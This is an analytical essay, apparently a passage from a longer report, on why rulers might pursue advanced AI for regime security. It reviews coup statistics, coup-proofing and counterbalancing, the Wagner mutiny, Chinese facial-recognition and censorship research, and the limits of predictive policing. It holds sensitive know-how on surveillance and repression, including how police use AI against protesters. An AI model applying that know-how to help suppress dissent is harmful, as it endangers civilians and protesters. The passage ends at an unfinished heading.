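# Regime security and coup-proofing as reasons for rulers to seek advanced AI

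## What threatens rulers at home and what protection costs them

Regime security is the safety of a ruler or ruling group from removal by people within the country. Political scientists study it mainly to explain how dictatorships last and end, but it can also help explain why a ruler might refuse an agreement with other states over artificial intelligence that would make the country rich and safe.

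Under the deal, states would limit the race for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and each would receive an assured share of the benefits. A country that signed would collect income from AI without having to win the race, and would have less reason to fear a rival winning it.

That may well be the better choice for the country. But AI may also help a ruler watch the public, check on officials and replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and a share of AI-created wealth does not obviously provide any of this. The internal-control payoff is what a ruler gains from these uses, apart from national income or power abroad. If it is large, and only an independent programme (a state's own effort to build frontier AI, which no foreign supplier or agreement controls) can deliver it, a ruler could sensibly turn down terms that suit the country. Its size depends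 first on how much danger rulers face at home and how well their present protection works.

### The ruler, the party and the nation

A ruler can lose power while his regime and country remain secure. In 1964 Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev as leader of the Soviet Union against Khrushchev's will, but the Communist Party went on ruling and the country was as safe from foreign attack as before. The reverse happened in Iraq. A US-led coalition routed the Iraqi army in 1991, and many observers expected Saddam Hussein's officers to overthrow him soon afterwards. He was still in office eight years later, when *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) examined how he, the Saudi royal family and Hafez al-Asad of Syria had made themselves so hard to remove.

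The interests of a ruler and a ruling party can also conflict directly, and the political scientist Milan Svolik explains why in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012). No court or other outside authority enforces agreements between a dictator and his allies, so only their threat to overthrow him stops him from taking their share of power. Because they can never be sure that a rebellion would succeed, they sometimes let a small encroachment pass, and each encroachment leaves them weaker against the next. After enough of them, the allies can no longer stop him, and the country has become what other scholars call a personalist regime, a dictatorship in which one person, rather than a party or a junta, controls appointments and policy. Svolik considers this outcome rare but systematic, and names Stalin and Castro among those who reached it. Committees and politburos that meet under fixed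 rules make it less likely because they let the allies see what the dictator is doing.

A surveillance system that showed a ruler every plot would make him safer and his colleagues less safe. A politburo and its general secretary could therefore disagree about whether to give up such a system in exchange for a settlement, even if both cared equally about the country.

### How dictators lose office

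Svolik divides the dangers of dictatorship into two problems: authoritarian control, the conflict between those who rule and the majority they exclude from power, and authoritarian power-sharing, the conflict between a dictator and the officials, party figures and generals he rules with. He found that regime insiders removed most of the dictators he studied, although popular accounts focus on mass protest. He counted every authoritarian leader who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. There were 316, and he could clearly establish how 303 of them fell.

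| How the leader lost office, 1946–2008 | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup (removal by regime insiders) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

In this count, "coup" means forced removal by any insider, with or without soldiers, which is why Khrushchev's fall belongs in the first row. The count leaves out dictators who died of natural causes or handed over power on schedule, which makes coups' share larger than it would be among all exits. The working paper *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites a separate dataset in which coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, almost the same proportion as Svolik's. It cites another in which they account for only about a third of all exits from autocratic office, though that is still more than any other single cause.

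Rulers who have fully subdued their allies face a different mix of dangers. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule in Libya, and Stalin died of a stroke.

Svolik's series also stops just before the Arab uprisings of 2011, in which protest helped to bring down four of the world's longest-ruling dictators, in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright 2020) concluded that mass mobilisation had become the most frequent and most destabilising threat to dictatorships. Rulers therefore face threats from both insiders and the public, and the two can overlap. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania faced a hostile crowd of about 100,000 in Bucharest, at a rally his own government had called. When a promise of higher salaries failed to calm the crowd, he ordered the security forces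 to disperse it. As protest spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days he was under arrest. In Svolik's terms the public removed Ceaușescu, although it was the army's refusal that decided the outcome.

### How rulers protect themselves against their own soldiers

Coup-proofing means taking measures that make a coup harder, and it can work for a long time. Arab states had 55 coup attempts between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, three of them in a single year. Hafez al-Asad took power in November 1970 and held it for three decades. His son succeeded him in 2000 and ruled until rebels drove him out in December 2024.

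Quinlivan finds five elements common to the Saudi, Iraqi and Syrian systems. The ruler fills the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to him by family, tribe or religion. He builds a second armed force alongside the regular army. He sets up several security agencies with overlapping duties that watch the soldiers and one another and report to him separately. He trains his regular officers well in the technical side of their work, and he funds all of these measures.

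Quinlivan calculates how few loyal people a ruler can draw on. Asad's own religious community, the Alawites, made up 12 per cent of Syria's population. If every Alawite man between 20 and 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 of them for every 1,000 Syrians, while keeping order by force in a conflict like Northern Ireland's could take as many as 20. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1 per cent of Iraq's population. A community needs more than 70,000 members to supply the lower ranks of one division, even if every man of the right age serves. A ruler can therefore staff a bodyguard or the top of an intelligence service with people he trusts, but he has to open a large field army to almost everyone.

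The overlapping agencies compensate for this. Iraq's Military Security Service had about 5,000 members, enough to place agents at every level of the army. In Syria, according to an account that Quinlivan cites, perhaps three or four security chiefs were allowed to telephone the president. The agencies depended on informers throughout the population, including the supposedly loyal groups, and recruited them with cash, privileges and threats. The Iraqi agencies held together because their members, after what they had done to the population, could not expect to change sides and live. When Kurdish rebels took one prison from 300 secret policemen and guards, none of the defenders survived.

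Quinlivan explains why a ruler who fears a coup might still pay to train regular officers well. Competent officers understand how much force a coup would need. If they expect to have to defeat the parallel army, they will want more units on their side. That requires more conspirators and more messages between them, which makes the security agencies more likely to hear of the plot.

Coup-proofing also makes armies less effective in war. Quinlivan's clearest example is the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Shortly before it, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the crossing of the Suez Canal. Syria put its tanks in two divisions behind the front and in Asad's Republican Guards, so the divisions that made the opening assault had surprise on their side but lacked the army's best equipment. The Iraqi army's chief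 of staff later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge. *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth 2016) reviews the statistical work and finds the same pattern across many wars. In battles between 1965 and 1999, attackers who had coup-proofed more heavily than the defender lost more men for each defender they killed.

A ruler can also get this protection from abroad. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, studied every autocracy since the Second World War that had a great-power patron. Support from the United States, Britain or France was not associated with how long a regime survived, whereas Soviet support lowered the risk of collapse. Casey argues that this is because Moscow imposed effective methods of coup prevention on its clients and the Western powers did not.

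### Does dividing the armed forces work?

The parallel army is a form of counterbalancing, which means keeping armed forces outside the regular army so that each can block the other. Erica De Bruin has studied counterbalancing with data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. In an interview, Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she points out that earlier work had looked mostly at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, so it could not show that counterbalancing kept them there. Her data also include rulers who counterbalanced and lost power.

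De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) found that coups against rulers who counterbalance are less likely to succeed. This is mainly because counterbalancing gives some soldiers an incentive to resist the plotters, rather than because divided forces find it harder to coordinate. Counterbalancing does not reduce the number of attempts, however, and creating a new security force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year because the existing army resents the new force. The kind of force may matter. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, the Strategy Bridge's review of her later book, reports that Sierra Leone and Cuba managed the change by creating paramilitary police, while Ghana's presidential guard and Mali's popular militia turned out worse for their founders. Across all the countries, new militias and new intelligence services raised the risk. A new agency to run AI surveillance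 of the officer corps might do the same, since the officers may well anticipate the surveillance.

Other researchers get different answers. Sudduth lists one study in which a larger paramilitary force, relative to the army, is associated with fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, while the number of separate military organisations makes no difference. In another, counterbalancing has a U-shaped relation to coup attempts and no relation to their success, which contradicts De Bruin. Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because rulers coup-proof when they expect a coup, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the precautions from the danger that prompted them. Using data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, Albrecht (2015) argues in *The Myth of Coup-Proofing* that sophisticated coup-proofing ends runs of repeated coups and gives a ruler time,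 but that the risk of falling to a coup stays high for as long as he is in office.

Rulers can also try to keep officers content through co-optation, by giving them money, posts or privileges. A ruler with an assured share of AI wealth could afford to do this generously, which is one argument that abundance favours a settlement. But according to Sudduth's review, better-funded armies are also better equipped to stage a coup, and the studies she cites find that higher military spending is associated with more successful coups. Officers used to the money may also launch a pre-emptive coup if they suspect that the ruler plans to cut it, and in a secretive regime that suspicion may be mistaken.

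### The Wagner mutiny

Russia's use of counterbalancing faced a short test in June 2023. According to an analyst at the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Vladimir Putin had long divided soldiers and police among rival members of his elite so that no single group could topple him. One of the rival forces was Wagner, Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenary company. That month the Defence Ministry moved, with Putin's approval, to bring companies like Wagner under contract. CEPA, a policy institute, links this change to Wagner's declining importance at the front in Ukraine. An opinion article in Common Dreams suggests that Putin's 14 June announcement placing Wagner under full ministry control provoked Prigozhin.

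On 24 June Wagner's men took the southern city of Rostov-on-Don without firing a shot, and a column drove towards Moscow. The mutiny lasted less than 24 hours. According to The World's *Wagner's mutiny punctured Putin's strongman image and exposed cracks in his rule* (2023), it ended with a bargain in which the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, got Putin to promise to drop the charges and let Prigozhin leave. On 23 August an explosion brought down Prigozhin's private jet and killed him.

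Observers at the time could not agree on whether to call Prigozhin's mutiny a coup, and he said his quarrel was with the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. The mutiny is mixed evidence on counterbalancing. None of the elites joined Prigozhin, which is how the system was meant to work. But Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that nobody resisted the mutiny even after Putin had called it a stab in the back, and De Bruin's explanation relies on resistance by other soldiers. The system had also armed the mutineers, and a change in the balance between rival forces gave them their grievance. *Russia after the Wagner mutiny*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), argues more generally that scattering armed groups makes them less able to act against the leadership but may in time destroy the state's monopoly on violence.

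### The guardianship dilemma

Scholars call the problem underlying these cases the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect the ruler is also strong enough to remove him, but if he weakens it for his own safety, it is less able to fight rebels and foreign armies.

R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev challenged this reasoning in 2015. Soldiers who seize power, they argued, inherit the enemy whom the ruler had hired them to fight. They have to win twice, once against the government and once against the enemy. A stripped-down version shows how this works. Let V be the value to the army of ruling, w its reward for staying loyal and p the chance that a coup succeeds. Let s be the chance of beating the enemy if the army stays loyal, and t the lower chance if it has just fought a coup. A coup pays when

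p × t × V > s × w.

This example uses the illustrative values V = 10, w = 3 and p = 0.5. When the external enemy is weak (s = 0.9, t = 0.8), a coup is worth 4.0 to the army and loyalty is worth 2.7, so the army rebels. When the enemy is strong (s = 0.6, t = 0.2), a coup is worth 1.0 and loyalty is worth 1.8, so the greater threat keeps the army loyal. McMahon and Slantchev argue that coups still happen, mainly because the ruler and his officers judge the danger differently and the ruler overestimates how much reason they have to stay loyal.

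Jack Paine replies that soldiers can also be disloyal without seizing power themselves, by standing aside or changing sides and letting the ruler's opponents win. A strong enemy then keeps them loyal only if they expect to do badly under the new government. An army that expects a revolution to destroy it will fight, but a professional army that expects to keep its ranks and pensions under a moderate successor may not. A ruler with that kind of army faces the dilemma again. Romania's soldiers abandoned their ruler in roughly this way in 1989.

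Paine's version seems to fit mass protest better, and McMahon and Slantchev's fits foreign war. Theirs implies that an agreement that makes the country safer from its rivals also removes one of the army's reasons to stay loyal. A settlement might therefore make the country richer but the officer corps more dangerous to the ruler.

*Dictators and Their Secret Police*, by Sheena Chestnut Greitens, describes a trade-off that rulers also face in organising their security forces. A ruler who fears a coup should keep his forces fragmented, so that no one commands enough of them to overthrow him, and exclusive, so that they come from groups loyal to him. A ruler who fears protest should make them unified, because rival agencies hide information from one another and duplicate work, and inclusive, because agents from a narrow minority have few contacts in the rest of society and cannot easily tell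 organisers from bystanders. Fragmented, exclusive forces tend to use more violence against civilians, partly because they know less. If protest has become the more frequent danger, many rulers now have forces designed to prevent coups, and they cannot merge and open up those forces without making a coup easier. They would therefore value anything that gave them the knowledge of a unified police force without giving anyone else command of one.

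### Informers, officials and soldiers

These measures are expensive and unreliable because rulers need people to carry them out, and people can lie, hold back or change sides. AI might reduce a ruler's dependence on three groups of these people.

Informers are the most numerous of the people who protect a ruler. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had one spy for every 66 citizens. Most dictatorships could never recruit, train and keep the loyalty of so many. Frantz and colleagues argue that digital surveillance doesn't require as many people, and in their cross-national data it is associated with a lower risk of protest.

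A ruler depends on officials to carry out policy and report on conditions in the country, but repression makes their reports unreliable because people who fear the government don't tell it what they think. Officials and soldiers are also the insiders who remove dictators. An AI system that read officials' messages and checked their figures against other records could show the ruler which of them were failing and perhaps which were plotting.

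Rulers rely on soldiers as a last resort against crowds, but those soldiers are a constant danger to them even when there is no crowd to face. Armed machines would not refuse to fire on a crowd out of sympathy, and rulers would not have to recruit them from a tribe that makes up a thousandth of the population to secure their loyalty. However, people would still have to build and maintain the machines and hold the codes that command them.

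## How Chinese police and censors use AI against unrest

The Stasi had one informer for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, China, with 1.4 billion people, would need about 21 million informers, as well as officers to recruit them, read their reports and work out which were lying.

China also offers the best evidence on whether software can do part of this work. It has the world's largest AI-assisted surveillance network. Its police buy much of the equipment from private companies, and the Ministry of Finance keeps a database of the contracts.

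### Police purchases after protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used those contracts to study whether police buy facial recognition because of unrest, and whether it reduces unrest afterwards.

To measure unrest, they took 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. They divided these into protests, demands (such as for aid or a change of policy) and threats (such as to boycott). They then searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to any of China's 7,837 facial-recognition firms. Police and other security bodies had issued about 28,000 of the contracts they found. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

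Police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. The study found that when a prefecture (the level of government below a province) had about 18 more unrest events, its police signed 0.7 more contracts for the technology in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Measured in standard deviations (how widely a figure usually varies), a rise of one in unrest led to a rise of about 0.20 in purchases. Purchases were only slightly higher than normal just before unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then faded. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and that response was about twice as large as the one for facial-recognition AI.

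This does not prove that unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have both more disputes and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, a source of variation in unrest that has no other obvious connection with the purchases. Thunder or poor visibility, for example, can affect whether a crowd gathers. The researchers took 18 measurements from the weather station nearest each prefecture and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather makes little difference on days when nobody wants to protest, so in making these predictions they also took into account whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day.

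Unrest predicted from the weather still led to more purchases, with an effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The exact size is uncertain because the procedure splits the data at random. When the researchers repeated it with 100 random seeds, the median estimate was 0.24. Bad weather might also change police budgets by hurting the local economy, but the result held when they controlled for local income and government revenue.

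### The effect on unrest

The AI's effect on unrest is harder to measure because police buy it where they have had unrest, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To get round this, Beraja and colleagues again used the weather. They checked whether weather that usually brings more unrest had a weaker effect in prefectures where the police had already bought more facial-recognition AI.

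| Equipment the police already had | Extra unrest from a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-prone weather (in standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Average stock of AI | 0.92 |
| Stock of AI one standard deviation above average | 0.69 |
| Average combined stock of AI and cameras | 0.91 |
| Combined stock one standard deviation above average | 0.34 |

A larger stock of AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and AI together with cameras cut it by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, perhaps because someone then has to go through the footage. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. The researchers also found no sign that past unrest or the career prospects of local leaders explained the result.

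The evidence has some weaknesses. The estimate for AI alone narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance in two of its four versions. In average weather, having more AI made almost no difference to unrest, and prefectures with more AI and cameras combined had more unrest, by about 0.25 standard deviations, possibly only because police equip the places with the most trouble. The study therefore measures how far AI weakens one trigger of unrest, not how much unrest China would have without AI. GDELT also relies on news reports, and the Chinese state controls the domestic press. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that counts from the broadcaster Radio Free Asia are very similar.

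*How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023) quotes Beraja as saying that the technology seems "effective in chilling unrest". Police might achieve this by identifying people at one protest and stopping them from joining the next. People might also stay at home because they believe the cameras will recognise them, whether or not the cameras can. The data cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters to a ruler because the second effect lasts only as long as people believe the cameras will recognise them.

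Police departments in the study were also hiring significantly fewer people a year after buying the AI, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. Someone still has to act on what the software finds, but the police seem to need fewer officers on the street.

### What the contracts did for the companies

The contracts also led the companies that won them to develop more software. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that received their first government contract from police in a prefecture with above-average unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, a rise of 48.6 per cent. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers and three or four were for government. Firms that won contracts from other public bodies in similarly restless places gained less,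 probably because police contracts give a firm money and large amounts of government data, which it can use to develop other products. The firms with police contracts also became more likely to export.

Repression and the AI industry therefore supported each other, as unrest led to contracts, which led to better software, which weakened unrest. Beraja and colleagues call the new software "frontier innovation", but they add in a note that most of it consists of small inventions that use an advanced technology rather than advancing it. A ruler whose police spend heavily on facial recognition may end up with a strong facial-recognition industry, but that is still far from a programme to build the most capable general-purpose models.

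They conclude that AI supplies one part of the state's capacity for coercion. They do not think that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or that it owes its AI industry mainly to repression.

### Language models in policing and the courts

The contracts in this study end in 2019 and the unrest data end in 2020, before police could buy large language models like those behind today's chatbots. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes what Chinese police have added since. It draws on tenders, police announcements, state media and job advertisements.

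China has no official count of its surveillance cameras, but one estimate puts the national Skynet project at 600 million, or about one for every 2.3 people. The harder task is combining the images with other records quickly enough to act on them, and several cities have built platforms called "city brains" to do this. The one in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, had at least 290,000 cameras in 2021. It handles rubbish collection and illegal parking as well as public order. In 2023 a town in Pudong sought software that would detect crowds in real time and raise an alarm, although the tender did not specify what sort of crowd would trigger it. According to a police newspaper, Hangzhou's system recognised a fugitive on the street and officers arrested him within 17 minutes.

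Local governments and police began adding language models to these systems in 2025. In February Hangzhou announced that its city brain was using R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to help process data, and many local police bureaus announced similar changes that year. One of them, in Weiyuan, a county in the western province of Gansu, reported that its new platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles' features using video feeds and other sensors. R1 is open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek publishes its parameters and anyone with enough computing power can run it. A county police bureau can therefore use a language model even if it couldn't build one.

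Ryan and colleagues judge that these uses are still at an early stage. They think the models mainly help officials handle large amounts of data and respond quickly, whether to a traffic accident or the start of a protest. They did not try to verify every claimed ability, and they warn that some may be marketing, since local officials want to look up to date and vendors want to sell.

Prosecutors also use AI in criminal cases. In Shanghai they use the 206 System, developed by the company iFlyTek, which reviews evidence and advises on whether to detain or release a suspect based on more than 50 variables, including his job and credit history. Defence lawyers can't see the data or the algorithm. A related system recommends sentences, and prosecutors who disagree with it must explain why, so it also serves as a check on officials. China's conviction rate was already 99.7 per cent in 2024, so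 AI can hardly raise it much, but it can save time. Prosecutors in Anhui province reportedly need 50 to 70 per cent less time to review certain common kinds of case.

### Censors and their software

In September 2025 a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay by the Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator Nathan Law, describes a man who joked to a colleague about Xi and immortality on the messaging app WeChat. The message stayed on his computer but vanished from his phone, and his colleague never received it.

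Human moderators once did most online censorship in China. By 2023 the country had 1.05 billion internet users, who wrote far more than moderators could read. The law makes companies responsible for what their users post, so the largest ones built AI tools to check it, and now sell those tools to smaller companies. In Baidu's system, for example, software first screens text, images, audio and video, and blocks or slows anything it rates as likely to break the rules. People then decide the doubtful cases, and their decisions are used to train the model.

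The companies' algorithms can also hide a post without deleting it, by pushing it down the search results or showing it to very few people. The user who wrote it may never find out that anyone interfered, and so has less reason to complain. The algorithms can also promote material that praises the government. Since March 2022 a regulation has required recommendation algorithms to follow "mainstream values".

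Chatbots add another form of censorship. Ryan and colleagues asked several models, in English and Chinese, about 200 politically sensitive images, including one of a march in support of the Dalai Lama. The Chinese model Qwen's English answer connected the march with a struggle for Tibetan autonomy and human rights. Its answer in Traditional Chinese described the picture briefly and was mostly about the inviolability of China's territory. People who ask a chatbot about a protest instead of searching for posts about it might receive the government's version without noticing that anything is missing.

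All this still takes many people. Ryan and colleagues read 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers. Employers wanted recruits who had "political acumen" and could spot stories about to become popular, because software has trouble with satire, coded language and changes in what the party considers sensitive. Most of the jobs asked for a degree, and the most common pay was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), less than the average wage in large cities. More than 3,000 recruitment companies supplied such staff that year, according to Open Technology Fund research cited by Ryan and colleagues. Part of the reviewers' job is to correct the software, which may help it replace them.

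It is unclear whether AI has made repression cheaper overall. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019 on "stability maintenance", its term for domestic security. The official military budget that year was 1,189.9 billion yuan. Law doesn't think anyone has established whether AI has reduced domestic security spending since then.

DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, a market too small to interest the companies. The state could not buy the models it wanted for internal control, so it has paid for its own. In 2023 the Education Ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that builds language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. One of its aims is a platform to monitor public opinion in those languages and give early warning of trouble.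 The models the state needs for this are small and specialised, and they do not have to match the best systems in the world.

### How repression spoils the data

AI needs examples of dissent to learn to detect it, but people who are afraid of the police avoid providing them. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. In an earlier abstract of the paper, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he called it the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" and described it as a trade-off between repression and information.

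To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that censors train a model on a million posts, 10,000 of which criticise the government. After a wave of arrests, nine out of ten critics stop posting or switch to hints and puns. The next model has only 1,000 open criticisms to learn from, and they come from the least cautious people. It may work well on ordinary days, when hardly anyone criticises the government. But when a crisis leads cautious people to say what they think, the model has to classify language that was missing from its training data.

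Yang tested the idea on Chinese censorship, in a study whose design is described in Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). To approximate the methods of working censors, he took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company used. He found that AI censored less accurately as censorship and repression increased, and that this loss of accuracy was greater during political crises. Adding more data did not easily solve the problem.

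If Yang is right, AI is least reliable when a ruler most needs it, and spending more on computing power won't fix the problem, because the missing material is what citizens have decided not to write. That weakens the case for an independent programme, at least for censorship. However, the results may apply less to newer language models, which were trained on a great deal of political argument from around the world. A censor can tell these models in ordinary words what to look for, without collecting thousands of examples, although they would still have to recognise newly invented puns.

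Official rules could make the problem worse. Ryan and colleagues describe a 2025 national standard that bars companies from training models on any source with more than 5 per cent "illegal or undesirable information". This keeps banned ideas out of public chatbots but may also make the same models worse at recognising those ideas.

Freer countries provide some of the missing data. Yang found that their existence can improve AI's ability to censor, because people there still discuss China openly. Yang and Roberts (2023) argue more generally in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies is valuable to repressive AI. Law thinks outside data helps less, because people in China use slang and coded references that differ from what Chinese speakers write on Western platforms. He cites simulations in which outside data did not make up for the biased data at home. He advises Chinese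 people abroad to write plainly so that they don't give the censors examples of coded speech.

Yang's findings concern text censorship and those of Beraja and colleagues concern facial recognition, which may explain why they seem to conflict. People who fear repression can change what they write more easily than their faces, and the state already holds identity-card photographs of almost everyone. Repression should therefore damage text censorship more than facial recognition, although people can also evade surveillance by wearing masks or leaving their phones at home.

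### Why predicting dissent is harder than identifying people

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that police face a tradeoff even with good data, because any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. If the police set it low, they catch more opponents but also harass more innocent people, who then have a reason to resent the government. If they set it high, they miss more opponents.

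The trouble is that real enemies are rare. Let b be the share of the population who are real threats, s the share of those threats that the system catches, and f the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who are real threats is then

(b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f).

Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99 per cent accurate, used on a million people of whom ten are threats. It will probably catch nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat. The police must either investigate thousands of innocent people or ignore the alarms.

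A system that wrongly flags 1 per cent of a million people produces 10,000 false alarms. The claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic seems too strong, because a better system could lower the error rate. At 0.01 per cent, the same million people would produce about 100 false alarms, which a police force could check by hand. A cheap and capable AI system might also investigate the 10,000 and discard most of them before any officer looked. If more capable models could do this, a ruler would have some reason to want better ones than he can buy now. This is probably the best argument for seeking frontier AI to monitor the public, but it is speculative.

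Anastasopoulos and Lian make two other arguments that depend less on accuracy. The first is that once the police rely on certain words or patterns of movement, their opponents avoid them, so the model is always learning from behaviour that has already changed. The second is that the data passes through officials and vendors who want to look successful. Local officials may hide unrest or exaggerate threats, depending on whether their superiors demand stability or vigilance, and better software doesn't remove either incentive.

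How much false alarms matter also depends on how the ruler treats innocent people. In Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale, early versions of a predictive policing platform wrongly marked some people as high risk. According to Ryan and colleagues, the police had orders to follow the platform without question. A government willing to detain so many innocent people will worry less about false alarms, though the detentions may create new opponents.

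During the pandemic, people in China had a "health code" on their phones, and its colour (green, yellow or red) determined whether they could travel. In 2022, when customers of rural banks in Henan province could not withdraw their money, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to protest. The officials did not need to predict who might protest, because they already had a list of names.

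A larger test came in November 2022, when people in several cities protested after nearly three years of lockdowns. They held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the censors no words to search for. The surveillance system did not prevent these "White Paper" protests, and on 7 December the government announced a broad relaxation of its Covid rules. But the system later helped police trace participants, including some who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer. Police visited them at home to warn them not to do it again. Anastasopoulos and Lian draw the same distinction. They accept that AI is good at confirming a suspect's identity, but think it far less reliable at picking out future troublemakers from millions of ordinary citizens.

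Something similar happened in Iran, but with many more deaths. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept breaking it. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. Even with the cameras, the regime still depended on men willing to shoot. It survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed 30,000.

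### Fewer protests, but not clearly longer rule

Data from many countries, analyzed by Frantz and colleagues, fit this pattern. Digital repression is associated with fewer protests but also with more violent repression, which suggests that governments use it alongside force rather than as a gentler substitute. Their category of digital repression is broad, and includes internet shutdowns and social media monitoring as well as AI. One likely reason for the link with violence is that police can use surveillance to identify whom to arrest.

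The link between digital repression and regime survival was small and statistically insignificant. Regimes rarely collapse, so the study could have missed a real effect. But a weak link also makes sense, because in Svolik's count insiders removed far more dictators than popular uprisings did, so a ruler can greatly reduce unrest and still face most of the danger of being removed.

None of this evidence shows that rulers seek frontier AI to control unrest. Chinese security agencies bought facial recognition from 1,095 firms, and the language models that police bureaus announced in 2025 came from a company that publishes them for anyone to use.

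## Using AI to watch officials and officers

Chinese police and censors mostly watch ordinary citizens, but a ruler has more to fear from his own officials and officers, who are harder to watch. They know how the surveillance works, and some of them run it. A ruler also can't detain many of them on weak evidence, because he needs capable people to run his army and provinces. And software has few examples of plots to learn from. Beraja and colleagues had thousands of episodes of unrest to study, whereas most countries have had only a handful of coup plots in living memory.

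### Why rulers appoint less able people

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in "Dictators and Their Viziers" why a ruler might not want the most capable subordinates. In their model, a dictator relies on a chief adviser, the vizier, who must decide whether to stand by him when a plot forms. An able vizier is better at judging which plots will succeed, which makes him useful but also means he knows when he would benefit from changing sides. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore tend to choose someone mediocre. In "Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent" (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls the model a "toy model", good for showing roughly how things work but not for precise forecasts.

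As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that three plots in ten are strong enough to succeed if the vizier joins them. He gets 4 for staying loyal, 10 for joining a plot that succeeds and nothing for joining one that fails. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones expects 0.3 × 10 = 3 from joining, so he stays loyal. One who can tell them apart joins every strong plot, because 10 is more than 4, so the ruler is safer with a vizier who can't.

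Better monitoring could change this. Let w be the reward for loyalty, B the gain from a successful betrayal, d the chance that the ruler detects a betrayal in time, and f the chance that he punishes a loyal vizier by mistake. An able vizier who sees a strong plot stays loyal if

(1 − f) × w > (1 − d) × B.

If the ruler detects 70 per cent of betrayals and never accuses anyone falsely, loyalty is worth 4 to the able vizier and betrayal is worth 3, so the ruler can keep him. But if the ruler also punishes 30 per cent of loyal viziers, loyalty is worth only 2.8 and the able vizier betrays him.

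Using an assured share of AI wealth to pay more for loyalty might not help, because whoever overthrew the ruler would presumably inherit that share, so B would rise too. If w and B both doubled, the vizier would make the same choice.

Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, offers another explanation for the trade-off. In his model, subordinates choose how loyal to be, and able ones have less reason to work for the ruler's survival because they have better prospects without him. Monitoring helps less with this problem, because an officer who does less than he could to save the ruler, as many did in Romania in 1989, may never send an incriminating message.

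### Zero Trust

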